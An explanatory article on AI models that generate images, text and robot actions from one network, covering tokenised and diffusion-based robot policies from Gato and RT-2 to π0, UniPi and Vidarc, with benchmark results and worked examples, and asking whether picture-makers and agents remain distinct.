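# AI models that produce images, text and actions from one network, and whether they leave a boundary between picture-makers and agents

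## Picture-making, acting and the tests that might separate them

An image generator is a neural network that turns a written request into a picture, while a robot policy turns camera images and an instruction into movements. Gato (2022) and RT-2 (2023) represented robot commands in the same format as text, and NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes one architecture that reads and generates language, images, video, audio and actions. When one network can both draw a cup and move one using the same weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), it is unclear whether "picture-maker" and "agent" are two kinds of system or two uses of the same system.

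One household task illustrates most of the ideas here. A robot arm is at a kitchen counter with a cup in front of it, and someone types "put the cup on the shelf".

### Tokens and noise

Most text-producing networks work on tokens. A token is one unit of the sequence that a network reads or writes, and it can stand for a piece of text, an image patch or a motor command. Given the tokens so far, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and runs the network again. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step, where the bar means "given":

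p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The formula does not depend on what the tokens represent. Motor commands, such as moving a gripper two centimetres to the left, are continuous quantities, but designers can divide each range into numbered bins and give each bin a token. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of 89 works, reports that binned commands work poorly for fast, dexterous movement and are slow to decode.

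Diffusion produces an output by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. During training, engineers mix a clean example x with noise ε and train the network to estimate the noise. Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Unified World Models*, write the mixture at noise level k as

xₖ = √ᾱₖ · x + √(1 − ᾱₖ) · ε

where ᾱₖ falls from about 1 (nearly clean) to about 0 (nearly pure noise). To make something new, the network starts from pure noise, estimates the noise in it, removes a portion and repeats. Flow matching is a close variant that mixes noise and data along a straight line and trains the network to predict the direction of travel from one to the other. Here too, x can be a picture, a video or a list of motor commands. Diffusion suits commands because it copes with several good answers at once. If half the recorded demonstrations grasp the cup by its handle and half by its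 rim, a network that averaged them would close the gripper somewhere in between, while a diffusion model samples one grasp or the other.

### Policies, training and benchmarks

A policy maps observations and an instruction to actions. The observations are usually camera images and the positions of the robot's joints. Most recent policies for robot arms predict an action chunk, a short sequence of motor commands from one call of the network, such as the first part of the reach towards the cup. Chunks limit how much small errors build up when the network predicts each command from the result of the last.

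Engineers mostly train policies by imitation. A person steers the robot by remote control while the system records the camera views and the person's actions, and the network learns to predict the actions from the views. The training objective doesn't measure whether the robot completed its task, such as putting a cup on a shelf. Zhu and colleagues describe the resulting policies as reliable in conditions like those in training but brittle elsewhere.

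In reinforcement learning, the robot instead tries the task, a reward scores the outcome, and training makes high-scoring actions more likely. The two methods can be used together. RECAP, which Kadam and Parsa describe, combines demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and expert corrections. It trains one function to estimate how well the task is going, uses it to judge how much better than expected each action turned out, and gives that judgement to the policy as an input. On the hardest of its tasks, which included laundry folding and espresso making, RECAP more than doubled throughput and roughly halved the failure rate.

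Researchers usually score a policy by its success rate, the share of attempts that complete the task. Five benchmarks recur:

- *LIBERO* (2023) has 130 standardised manipulation tasks in simulation, which test how knowledge carries over between tasks.
- *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) changes LIBERO scenes in seven ways: camera, robot, wording of the instruction, light, background, noise and object layout.
- *RoboCasa* (2024) has 100 simulated household tasks set mainly in kitchens, which *RoboCasa365* (2026) extends to 365.
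- RoboLab, from Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026), in *RoboLab*, has 120 simulated pick-and-place tasks for policies that trained only on real-world data.
- *RoboArena* (2025) ranks policies through double-blind, paired comparisons on physical robots, with evaluators free to choose the tasks.

A high LIBERO score is weak evidence of general skill. Policies often train and test in nearly identical LIBERO scenes, as Yang and colleagues point out, and many scores are now close to the maximum. OpenVLA-OFT, an open robot model, averages 97.1% on LIBERO but 69.6% on LIBERO-Plus, and only 56.4% on the LIBERO-Plus tests that change the camera. RoboLab leaves more room for improvement, because the best of the five models its designers tested completed 28.0% of attempts.

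### Three families of model

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy built on a pretrained model that reads images and text. Given an image of a cup on a counter and an instruction to pick it up, a VLA outputs the arm movement towards the cup. A world model predicts what a camera will show next, typically after a given action. Given a proposed arm movement, it outputs frames of the cup rising or toppling, but it does not choose the movement. A world-action model (WAM) is a policy that also predicts future observations, usually by adapting a video generator. It outputs both the movement and the frames.

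The usual argument for WAMs is about what each pretrained model has already learned. A vision-language model knows what "cup" and "shelf" mean but learns about physics only from robot recordings. A video generator has learned how scenes change but is weaker at following language. In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) object that the two labels combine three separate choices: the pretrained model, the training loss on future frames, and whether the components that predict the future are kept at run time. They kept the policy of an existing WAM fixed and replaced its video-generation loss with a loss for predicting compressed encodings of recorded future frames. The robot's success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 55.3% to 64.5%, although the new version generated no frames in training or in use. With the same recipe, a policy built on a vision-language model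 reached 81.1% and one built on an image generator reached 80.0%. The architectures also differed in other ways, so the last two figures do not settle which pretrained model is better, but they do suggest that learning from future frames matters more to a robot's performance than generating them.

### Four distributions from one joint distribution

Let o be what the robot observes now, ℓ the instruction, a the next action chunk and f the frames that the camera will record while the robot carries it out. Lu, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control*, divide the work of a WAM into four distributions, which in this notation are:

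- Imitation, p(a | o, ℓ): which commands would a demonstrator issue, given this view and this instruction?
- Video generation, p(f | o, ℓ): what will the camera show as the cup goes to the shelf?
- Forward dynamics, p(f | o, a): what will the camera show if the arm makes this particular movement?
- Inverse dynamics, p(a | o, f): which movement leads from this view to that one?

All four come from one joint distribution over everything in the recordings, p(o, ℓ, a, f). Fixing the observation and the instruction leaves p(f, a | o, ℓ), and the product rule of probability splits that in two ways:

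p(f, a | o, ℓ) = p(f | o, ℓ) · p(a | o, f, ℓ) = p(a | o, ℓ) · p(f | o, a, ℓ)

Imitation and video generation appear here directly. The two dynamics terms also include ℓ, the typed text, which the list omits. Omitting it is a mild assumption for forward dynamics, because a cup falls the same way whatever someone typed. For inverse dynamics, omitting it is safe when the frames show enough to identify the movement.

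Suppose 100 recordings of the cup task share the same opening view and instruction. In 60 of them the operator grasps the handle, and the cup ends upright in 54 and on its side in 6. In the other 40 the operator grasps the rim, and the cup ends upright in 20 and on its side in 20. These four counts give the joint distribution of grasps and outcomes. Imitation grasps the handle 60% of the time. Video generation shows an upright cup 74% of the time. Forward dynamics predicts an upright cup for 90% of handle grasps and 50% of rim grasps. Inverse dynamics, given a final frame with an upright cup, infers a handle grasp with probability 54/74, or 73%.

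A perfect imitator still grasps the rim 40% of the time, even though that grasp topples half the cups in the data. Sampling a future frame first and then inferring the action from it gives the same 60–40 split, since 0.74 × 54/74 + 0.26 × 6/26 = 0.60. In theory, then, drawing the future before acting makes no difference. If it helps a real robot, there must be another reason. The two steps may be easier to learn than the single one, ordinary video without recorded commands can train the first step, or some part of the system may pick good futures instead of sampling typical ones.

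Zhu and colleagues obtained all four distributions from one diffusion network by giving the frames and the actions separate noise levels. Replacing a variable with pure noise removes it from consideration, because noise carries no information, and supplying a clean value fixes it. Denoising the actions yields the imitation policy if the frames are pure noise, and inverse dynamics if they are clean. Denoising the frames yields video generation if the actions are pure noise, and forward dynamics if they are clean. The network can also learn from videos without recorded actions, because training can hold the actions at full noise. *One Transformer Fits All Distributions in Multi-Modal Diffusion at Scale* (2023) had already used noise levels this way to draw every distribution over paired data from a single network. *LDA-1B* (2026) later added written instructions to the robot version.

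### A requested picture and a predicted frame

An image generator asked for "a cup on a shelf" can show any cup on any shelf from any angle, whereas a robot model's predicted frame must show the actual cup and shelf as seen through the robot's camera. The difference is smaller when a user uploads a photograph of a counter and asks for an edit. The generator then samples an image given the photograph o and the request ℓ, which has the same form as video generation with a single frame.

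Black, Nakamoto and colleagues (2023) built a robot system on that likeness in *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models*. They reasoned that doing a task amounts to editing the image of the workspace as the command requires. They took InstructPix2Pix, which edits pictures from written instructions, and trained it further on videos of people and robots to draw the scene a limited number of steps ahead. This drawn scene, the subgoal, had to be near enough for a separate policy to reach and far enough ahead to make progress. For the cup, a subgoal might show the gripper closed around the handle. The policy moved the arm towards the subgoal for a fixed number of steps, and the editor then drew a new one from the latest camera view.

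A picture can please a viewer without being useful to a robot. In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026) gave the same frozen policies goal images from nine generators in CALVIN, a simulator for chains of manipulation tasks. Success correlated strongly with whether the picture showed the right object in the right final place (a rank correlation of about 0.9) and had almost no relation to photorealism. On single steps with one policy, the success rate was 73.1% with images from their small fine-tuned editor, 63.3% with images from Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, and 73.6% with photographs of the true outcome. Over five chained steps, it was 30.9% with their editor and 4.4% with Gemini. These results come from simulation, and on a second benchmark, modelled on a real robot, Gemini came first with 12.5% to their editor's 10.4%.

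General video models can also produce videos that look right but can't be used to control a robot. In NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, the experimenters gave Google's Veo 3.1 one frame of a robot arm beside a toaster and asked for a video of the arm pushing the lever and then picking up an orange. The motion was smooth and the order correct, but the two-fingered gripper turned into a four-fingered hand, which no command to the real gripper could produce. The Decoder's *World Action Models give robots the ability to simulate consequences* reports that many visually convincing video models had near-zero success on a benchmark that checks whether a generated video can be turned into a movement a robot can execute.

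Detailed prompts can partly close the gap between picture-making and acting. *Open-HumanWAM* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT Image 2.5, a general image generator, to draw goal images for a robot policy in simulation. The prompts marked the objects to move and told the generator to preserve the camera view, object sizes and everything else on the table. Another AI model passed 90.7% of the 7,032 images in a first review, which covered only what was visible in the picture and did not check whether a robot could physically achieve the result.

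### Four candidate tests

Four features might separate a device that makes pictures from one that acts. They are informal, unlike the mathematical definitions of agency that some researchers have proposed, and a system may have any one of them without the others.

The simplest test is to check what kind of output the network produces. A grid of pixels showing the cup on the shelf counts as a picture, and a list of joint angles counts as an action. Anyone using this test has to decide whether to look at the output of the network or of the machine it controls. Kadam and Parsa mention that Google's Gemini 4 models control robot arms by writing and running code, so the network produces text, which then makes the arm move.

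The deployment, not the network, determines what the output is connected to. An image of the cup on the shelf can go to a screen or to a policy that treats it as a target, as in the pipeline that Ma and colleagues built. The file may be identical in both cases. A test based on this connection needs a limit on the length of the chain from output to effect, because a person who sees the picture on the screen might also move the cup.

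Another possible test is whether the system receives the results of each output as input before it chooses the next one. Engineers call this a closed loop. A robot that checks its camera after each chunk of actions can correct for a slipping cup, while one that plays back a fixed movement with its camera off cannot. The results must be events outside the network, since a text generator also rereads its own tokens and a diffusion model reprocesses its own half-finished image. DreamZero, a WAM from NVIDIA, takes in outside results. After each action chunk, it replaces the frames it had predicted with the frames the camera recorded.

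A system was selected for effects if training favoured its outputs because of what they brought about. Imitation learning favours commands that match recorded demonstrations, while reinforcement learning favours commands that put the cup on the shelf. Both can lead to the same movement, so an investigator can't tell which was used by watching the robot and has to know how engineers trained it. Two questions must be decided before anyone can use the test. The first is whether an imitator inherits selection for effects from its human demonstrators, who chose their movements because those movements worked, even though its own training selected only for matching. The second is whether human approval is part of "the world". If it is, an image generator trained on people's ratings also counts as selected for effects, because training favoured its outputs for their effect on the raters.

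## Gato and RT-2: robot commands as tokens

Gato and RT-2 learned by imitation and produced robot commands the way a language model produces text, one token at a time. DeepMind, an AI lab owned by Google's parent company, released Gato in May 2022, and Google DeepMind released RT-2 in July 2023. Neither model could make pictures, but they removed a different boundary first, between networks that answer questions and networks that move robots.

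### Gato's single sequence

Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, set out to train one network on anything they could lay out as a sequence. Gato is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and has about 1.2 billion weights. Its designers kept it that small so that it could control a physical robot arm in real time. They converted each kind of data in its own way:

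- Text becomes pieces of words from a vocabulary of 32,000, which take the numbers 0 to 31,999.
- An image becomes a series of patches, each 16 pixels by 16. A small network turns every patch into a vector, a list of values that the transformer can read. Patches have no numbers in the vocabulary.
- Button presses in a video game become integers from 0 to 1,023.
- Continuous quantities, such as joint torques (the turning forces at a robot's joints), go onto a scale from −1 to 1. Software sorts them into 1,024 equal bins with the numbers 32,000 to 33,023, so a torque of 0.3 becomes token 32,665.

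The ranges for text and buttons overlap. Token 5 may be a piece of a word or a joystick move, depending on the context.

For each time step, Gato's sequence holds the observations (text, then image patches, then readings such as joint angles), a separator and the action. To run Gato on a task, an operator prompts it with part of a successful demonstration. Gato then produces an action one token at a time, software converts the tokens back into torques or button presses, and the next observation joins the sequence.

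Images take up most of Gato's context window, which holds 1,024 tokens. The block-stacking robot's two cameras each deliver 128 by 128 pixels, which together make 128 patches per step, at one token per patch. The window therefore covers fewer than eight steps, or less than 0.4 seconds of movement at 20 steps per second. Reed and colleagues added a memory at run time that carries over some earlier computation.

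### What Gato learned to predict

Training scored only some of the tokens. If s₁, …, s_L is the sequence and m_l is 1 for text and action tokens and 0 for everything else, the training loss is

loss = − Σ m_l · log p(s_l | s₁, …, s_{l−1})

Tokens with m_l = 0 still serve as input, but the training loss excludes Gato's predictions of them. These tokens include image patches and sensor readings. DeepMind therefore never trained Gato to produce images. It can caption a photograph but can't generate one, and it doesn't predict what its camera will show next. Reed and colleagues mention predicting images only as possible future work.

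Gato's 604 training tasks consist of 596 control tasks and eight datasets of text and images. The control tasks supplied about 85% of the training examples, mostly recordings of specialist agents. Each simulated environment had one or more of these specialists, and most had learned by reinforcement learning, whereas Gato only imitated the recordings. On a scale from 0% for random behaviour to 100% for the specialist's performance, Gato scored above 50% in simulation on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, or about three quarters. The total of 604 seems to include the eight text and image datasets, which have no expert score, but leaving them out barely changes the share.

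### One general ability or many separate skills

Reed and colleagues predicted that scaling up the same approach would produce a useful general-purpose agent. A sceptic could argue that Gato was hundreds of separate skills stored in one network. If Gato instead had a general ability, training on unrelated tasks should make a new task easier to learn.

To find out, Reed and colleagues held four tasks out of training. They pretrained versions of a smaller network, with 364 million weights, on different selections of data, then gave each a few demonstrations of the new task. On two simulated physics tasks, swinging up a pole and assembling parts, pretraining on everything worked best, ahead of pretraining on tasks from the same family. Pretraining on text and images alone did not help with the pole and made assembly worse. In a three-dimensional game about collecting apples, text and images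 helped, but pretraining on the same family of games was enough to come close to the maximum score. In an Atari boxing game, a network starting from random weights seemed to do better than any of the pretrained ones.

Other results count against a general ability. A network of Gato's full size that trained only on Atari games beat the average human in 44 of them, while Gato reached that level in 23. Reed and colleagues took this as a sign that a larger Gato would do better, but it also means that training on hundreds of other tasks had not made Gato good at Atari. Showing Gato a demonstration in a new environment, without further training, did not significantly improve its performance. The researchers attributed this to its short context window.

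The best evidence that pretraining helped Gato learn a new task came from the robot arm. All the stacking data in pretraining showed the robot putting a red block on a blue one. After further training on 500 demonstrations of blue on green, with some simulated ones mixed in, Gato succeeded in 60% of trials on the real robot, compared with 0.5% for a network that learned the task from scratch. The gain was large, but it came from pretraining with the same arm and similar blocks.

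In *RT-1*, Google roboticists Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) pointed out that Gato had learned effectively one task on real robots, stacking coloured blocks. The 2023 paper on *RoboCat*, a robot model built on Gato's architecture, also describes Gato's manipulation abilities as limited. On this evidence, Gato reused what it had learned across similar tasks, but little of what it learned from words and pictures carried over to movement.

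### RT-2's commands as text

In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) tried to get that missing transfer by taking networks that could already answer questions about images and training them to output robot commands as well. They used two vision-language models, PaLI-X (in versions with 5 and 55 billion weights) and PaLM-E (12 billion), and added no new weights to either. Both models take in images and text but output only text.

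A command has eight parts: a flag that can end the task, three displacements of the gripper (x, y and z), three rotations, and how far the gripper is extended. RT-2's designers cut the range of each of the seven continuous parts into 256 equal bins, a scheme that they took from RT-1. For a value v between a lower limit and an upper limit, the bin number is

bin = 256 · (v − lower) / (upper − lower), rounded down, with 255 as the maximum

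In this example, the arm should move 3 cm forward (x) and 2 cm to the left (negative y), turn 15° about the vertical axis and set the gripper to 1. The illustrative limits are ±10 cm for each displacement, ±30° for each rotation and 0 to 1 for the gripper.

- x: 256 · 13/20 = 166.4, so bin 166.
- y: 256 · 8/20 = 102.4, so bin 102.
- z: no movement, which is the middle of the range, so bin 128.
- First two rotations: none, so bin 128 for each.
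- Third rotation: 256 · 45/60 = 192, so bin 192.
- Gripper: the top of the range, so bin 255.

The full command is the string "1 166 102 128 128 128 192 255", with the flag first. The flag is 1 in the examples that Brohan and colleagues print, even when a task has only begun, so 1 presumably means "continue". Each displacement bin is about 0.8 mm wide, so a decoder that uses the middle of the bin is off by at most about 0.4 mm.

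The first sample command in the RT-2 paper has seven numbers instead of eight. *Open X-Embodiment* (2023) repeats the seven-number command, although it also lists eight dimensions. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, gives a complete string but interprets the numbers as target coordinates. In RT-2 they are displacements from the gripper's current pose, so 128 means no movement.

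PaLI-X has a separate token for every integer up to 1,000, so its version of RT-2 uses those tokens for robot commands. PaLM-E doesn't, so for its version the designers gave new meanings to the 256 tokens that the model used least.

### Training on web and robot data together

Each robot example consists of an image, a question about what action the robot should take to do the task, and the answer, which is the string of numbers. The demonstrations came from the RT-1 dataset, which people recorded over 17 months by remotely controlling 13 robots in office kitchens. Brohan and colleagues mixed these with the web images, captions and questions that the networks had first trained on. Robot data made up about half of the mixture for PaLI-X and two thirds for PaLM-E.

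RT-2 was trained on web data and robot data together, a method called co-fine-tuning, to keep the network from forgetting what it learned from the web. Compared with further training on robot data alone, co-fine-tuning raised the 55-billion-weight model's average success under unfamiliar conditions from 52% to 62%. The 5-billion-weight model gained only about two percentage points. Pretraining mattered far more, since a 5-billion-weight network trained from scratch succeeded 9% of the time.

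### A filter between answering and moving

A language model normally chooses each token from its whole vocabulary. When the prompt contains a robot task, RT-2's software lets it choose only from the valid action tokens. For ordinary questions about images, the whole vocabulary stays available. If A is the set of valid action tokens, the probability of a token x in A becomes

p′(x) = p(x) / Σ p(a), summed over every a in A

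and all other tokens get a probability of zero.

Suppose a confusing instruction leads the network to put 97% of its probability on words, 2% on the token 128 and 1% on the token 140. Without the filter, the network would probably output a sentence. The filter rules out words, so the software picks 128 two times in three and 140 otherwise. This guarantees that the robot can execute the output, but not that the command is sensible.

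The division between answering and moving is thus partly a software filter outside the network, which an engineer could change without altering the network's weights. Even without the filter, RT-2 would probably still produce valid commands much of the time, because training has taught it to respond to robot questions with numbers. The tokens cause movement only when software passes them to an arm. In the PaLI-X version, the same token means "no displacement" in a robot command and "128" in an answer about how many beans are in a jar, but software sends it to the arm only in the first case.

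One variant of RT-2 blurs the division further by putting words and movement commands in the same output, so the filter cannot apply to all of it. Brohan and colleagues briefly trained the PaLM-E version to write a short plan before each command. When told that the user was hungry, it wrote that it would pick up a chocolate bar and then gave the eight numbers. The researchers observed that this variant could handle more complicated requests, but they give only examples, not success rates.

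### What RT-2 could and could not do

Brohan and colleagues ran about 6,000 trials, most on real robots. All the policies learned from the same robot data. RT-1 has 35 million weights and no vision-language pretraining. R3M and VC-1 are pretrained image encoders attached to an RT-1 policy. MOO uses a vision-language model to mark the target object in the image, and RT-1's network controls the movement. The numbers are percentages of successful trials.

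| Policy | Familiar tasks | New objects (easy / hard) | New objects, backgrounds and rooms (average) | Emergent skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 45 | 32 / 14 | 12 | not tested |
| VC-1 | 63 | 34 / 10 | 10 | 11 |
| RT-1 | 92 | 31 / 43 | 32 | 17 |
| MOO | 75 | 58 / 48 | 35 | not tested |
| RT-2 (PaLI-X, 55 billion) | 91 | 70 / 62 | 62 | 60 |
| RT-2 (PaLM-E, 12 billion) | 93 | 84 / 76 | 62 | 40 |

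RT-2 did no better than RT-1 on familiar tasks, even though it has more than 300 times as many weights. It did better only under new conditions. However, PaLM-E's original training data included robot images similar to some in the tests, but without any motor commands.

"Emergent skills" are those that need knowledge absent from the robot data. The robot had to move an apple to the number 3, a can to a picture of a heart, or a banana near the sum of two plus one. The PaLI-X version of RT-2 scored 82% on symbols (against 16% for RT-1), 46% on reasoning (against 16%) and 53% on recognising people (against 20%). In the best-known test, the robot had to move a can of Coca-Cola to a photograph of Taylor Swift. In an interview quoted by Lee, team member Karol Hausman recalled this as the moment when they saw that knowledge from the internet could guide a robot's movements.

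That result is weaker than its fame suggests. RT-2 attempted three celebrity instructions five times each, so 53% is 8 successes out of 15. Lee describes three photographs on the counter, and a robot that always carried the can to a random one would succeed about 5 times. The symbol tests are better evidence. When told to move a can near an X, a 3 or a Y, RT-2 succeeded in 14 of 15 attempts (93%).

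Brohan and colleagues report that web training gave the robot no new physical skills and only let it use those in the robot data in new situations. RT-2 did poorly at wiping with a towel, using tools, folding, and grasping an object by a particular part such as a handle. It could probably identify the cup on the counter but might not manage to take it by the handle. When asked to push unfamiliar objects, it sometimes went to the right one but failed to control it, and in one case a pen rolled off the table. It was also slow. The largest version ran in a data centre and sent the robot one to three commands per second.

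### Why bins gave way to compressed tokens

Binned tokens became a serious problem when robots needed faster control. A robot with two arms may need 14 values per time step and 50 steps per second. Binning turns one second of movement into 700 tokens, which the network has to produce one at a time.

Fast sampling produces too many tokens, and Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025) showed in *FAST* that it also spoils the training signal. An arm barely moves in a fiftieth of a second, so each token is nearly the same as the previous one for that joint. A network can get a low training loss by copying the previous token, without learning how to do the task. The researchers demonstrated this with a small network that had to draw a smooth curve through four points. As they sampled the same curves more finely, from 25 up to 800 steps, the error rose steeply until the network simply repeated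 its first value.

To address this, FAST compresses the movement before a model trains on it. It takes one second of commands, scales them to a standard range and applies the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites a series of values as a sum of waves, from slow to fast. JPEG uses the same transform to compress pictures. A smooth movement needs only a few slow waves, and an arm moving at constant velocity needs just one number per velocity component. FAST rounds the size of each wave to an integer, which turns most of them into zeros. It then lists the slow waves of all the joints first and merges common combinations of numbers into single tokens, as language models do with letters.

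Switching from binned tokens to FAST tokens cut a shirt-folding robot's output from 700 tokens per second to 53. For a robot receiving five commands per second, the cut was only from 35 to 20. Policies with binned tokens made no progress on folding shirts or clearing a table, while policies with FAST tokens learned both tasks. Binning had looked adequate in RT-2 partly because RT-2 issued so few commands per second.

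### The action expert

Physical Intelligence, a company co-founded by five roboticists from Google, had already tried an alternative to writing actions as tokens from a vocabulary in *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024). *π0* adds an "action expert" to a vision-language model with 3 billion weights. The expert is a second set of 300 million weights that handles only the robot's joint positions and commands, and it can use what the larger model computes from the images and the instruction. It produces a chunk of 50 actions at once by flow matching, which turns random noise into a movement in ten steps, and no bins limit the actions' precision. If the noise for one joint is 0.8 and the right command is 0.2, a perfect network changes the value by −0.06 at each step.

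π0 controls robots with a method adapted from image generation. It builds on Transfusion, which trains one transformer to write text token by token and to make images by removing noise. Black and colleagues used motor commands in place of the pieces of an image, so π0 itself doesn't generate images. They also found that the robot performed better when the model had separate weights for the commands.

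In tests on five tasks, a version of π0 with limited training outperformed OpenVLA, a larger model that uses binned tokens. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoding, because OpenVLA also predicts one action at a time instead of a chunk. Pertsch and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training π0's own vision-language model to write FAST tokens. This model, π0-FAST, matched the original's performance on the robot with one fifth of the training computation, and it followed instructions more closely. But it needed about 750 milliseconds to compute one second of movement, compared with 100 for the original. It had to produce 30 to 60 tokens in sequence, each with the full language model, while the original took ten steps with the much smaller expert.

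*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) combines the two. The larger part of the network learns to predict discrete action tokens, and the expert learns to produce continuous movement. Training corrections from the expert do not pass back into the larger part. If they did, Kadam and Parsa explain, an untrained expert could damage what the vision-language model has already learned. At run time the robot uses the fast expert, so the tokens are mainly for training. Kadam and Parsa call flow-matching experts the current default in leading systems. π0.7, a later model in the same family, also receives goal images from an image generator.

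π0's action expert partly restores the separation between producing text and issuing robot commands. An engineer couldn't remove part of RT-2 to leave a model that only answers questions, because the same weights produce both text and commands. Removing the expert from π0 would take away its ability to issue commands. Kadam and Parsa still count π0 as a single network because the expert connects to the rest at every layer.

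Some recent models still use tokens for actions. VLA-0, which Kadam and Parsa's survey covers, writes actions as plain numbers in text without changing the vision-language model, and reportedly beats several more elaborate designs on LIBERO. Other researchers now train networks to create the action tokens, whereas FAST uses a fixed transform. *FASTer* (2025) combines learned tokens with an action expert and generates the tokens in blocks to save time. *ActionPiece* (2026) trains its tokens to preserve the physical order of movements, so that neighbouring codes stand for similar motions.

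## UniPi and its successors: a predicted video turned into robot commands

RT-2 and π0 turn a camera image and an instruction directly into commands. UniPi first generates a video of the task, then works out which commands would make the robot match it. Du, Yang and colleagues (2023), who introduced UniPi in *Learning Universal Policies via Text-Guided Video Generation*, wanted a format that very different machines could share. The joint angles of one arm are useless to an arm of another shape, but a video of a cup going onto a shelf looks much the same whichever arm lifts it. The internet also has a great deal of video and very few recorded robot commands.

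### From instruction to video to movement

Given a view of the counter and the instruction "put the cup on the shelf", UniPi works in four steps:

1. A video diffusion model generates a few widely spaced frames, starting from the current view and ending with the cup on the shelf.
2. More diffusion fills in the frames between them.
3. A small, separate inverse dynamics model infers the commands from the frames.
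4. The robot executes the commands in order.

In the notation used earlier, UniPi samples f from p(f | o, ℓ) and then infers a from p(a | o, f). Only the inverse dynamics model needs recordings of commands. The recordings can come from a simulator and can show clumsy movements, because the model only has to learn which command causes which change in the picture. The video generator therefore determines what the robot does. If the video shows the arm pushing the cup off the counter, the inverse dynamics model outputs the commands for that.

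Ordinary text-to-video models generate their own opening scene, and its details drift during the video. Du and colleagues therefore made the real first frame an input during training and attached a copy of it to every noisy frame. In a simulated task of placing one block in relation to another, a version without these changes or the coarse-to-fine steps succeeded 12.4% of the time. Supplying the first frame raised this to 34.7%, adding the copies then raised it to 39.4%, and adding the coarse-to-fine steps raised it to 53.2%.

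UniPi could in principle generate a new video after every action, but a highly realistic video could take a minute to make. To save computation, Du and colleagues ran the system open loop in all their experiments, so the robot carried out all the commands from the first video without adjusting to later camera images.

### UniPi's results

In the main experiment, a simulated robot had to pick up a white block, place it in a bowl to colour it, and put it on a plate in a stated position. The researchers trained the generator on 200,000 videos of a scripted robot and held back 30% of the instructions for testing. On these unseen instructions, UniPi succeeded in 60.1% of simple placements and 46.1% of placements relative to another block. The best of four baselines succeeded in 13.2% and 9.6%.

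One of those baselines, Diffuser, also used diffusion but generated joint movements instead of frames, and scored 12.5% and 9.6%. Generating future frames first makes no difference for a perfect model, as the cup recordings showed, so the gap suggests that predicting frames and then deriving actions from them was easier to learn than predicting actions directly. UniPi also beat the baselines on three new tasks after training on ten others. Its success rates ranged from 45.7% to 75.5%, compared with 10.5% to 21.7% for the best baseline on each task.

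The evidence from real robots was weaker. Du and colleagues pretrained the generator on 14 million captioned videos and a much larger set of captioned images, then trained it further on recordings of a physical robot arm. They used a classifier to check whether the last frame of each generated video showed a completed task. It rated 77.1% of the videos as completed, against 72.6% without the pretraining. These figures measure how the videos end, and a robot might still fail to follow them.

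UniPi's advantage over direct policies did not last. *Video Generators are Robot Policies* (Liang, Tokmakov and colleagues, 2025) reprints results for ten LIBERO tasks on which UniPi succeeded 0% of the time and π0, a direct policy, succeeded 85% of the time.

### How an error in the picture becomes an error in the movement

Suppose the camera is one metre from the gripper and has a focal length of 500 pixels. A sideways movement of Δu pixels at distance z then corresponds to a real movement of

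Δx = z · Δu / 500

so one pixel is 2 mm. The video generator draws two frames of the gripper approaching the cup's handle, the first with the gripper at pixel column 300 and the second with it at column 310. The inferred command is to move 1,000 · 10 / 500 = 20 mm to the right.

Suppose that the generator draws the second gripper four pixels too far to the right, at column 314. The command becomes 28 mm. If the open gripper has 5 mm of clearance on either side of the handle, an error of 8 mm brings one finger down on top of it. Errors in size can cause larger position errors. A gripper 10 cm wide should appear 50 pixels wide at this distance. If the generator draws it 48 pixels wide and the inverse dynamics model judges distance by size, it will place the gripper about 4 cm too far away. Small errors can also add up. One extra pixel of movement per frame puts the gripper 2 cm off after ten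 frames, and an open-loop system cannot detect the error.

In *What Limits Cross-Task Generalization in World Action Models?*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2026) shifted the gripper by four pixels relative to the object in 200 short recorded segments from simulation. The share of segments that a robot could execute fell from 75.5% to 23.0%, although human raters still found 86.0% of the altered videos plausible. A comparable edit to the background lowered that share only to 72.5%.

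### Reading the generator's hidden layers

A video generator can pass on values from its hidden layers as well as finished frames. In Video Policy, which Liang and colleagues built on the open generator Stable Video Diffusion, a second diffusion network reads values from five of these layers at every denoising step, so the two networks denoise the video and the actions together.

The researchers first trained the generator on videos of robots doing the tasks, then froze it and trained the action network on top. On RoboCasa, this two-stage version averaged 63% success with 50 demonstrations per task, while one that learned video and actions together averaged 57%. The two-stage version had twice as many training steps in total, which may account for part of the gap. Without the additional training on robot videos, success was 9%, so general knowledge of motion learned from the internet was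 far from enough.

Liang and colleagues also trained the generator on videos of all 24 RoboCasa tasks but gave the action network commands for only 12 of them. The system generalised to the other 12, whereas a standard policy trained on the same commands barely did. They concluded that the video generator was serving as the policy and that the action network was mostly an interface to it. Some failures on a physical robot fit this conclusion, because the predicted video had often been unrealistic when the robot failed to stack cups or stand objects upright.

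### Returning real observations to the generator

*Vidarc* (Feng, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses UniPi's open loop. Its video generator makes frames in order and stores its calculations for earlier frames so that it need not repeat them. After the robot executes a chunk of actions, the software replaces the stored calculations for the predicted frames with calculations for the frames the camera recorded, so the next prediction starts from what happened.

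Feng and colleagues also gave extra weight in the generator's training loss to the pixels that matter for inferring actions, mostly those showing the robot arm. Their inverse dynamics model learns a mask that identifies these pixels. Vidarc succeeded 80.7% of the time on 14 simulated tasks. This fell to 74.6% without the extra weight and to 66.8% without the real observations, so the observations helped more than the weighting.

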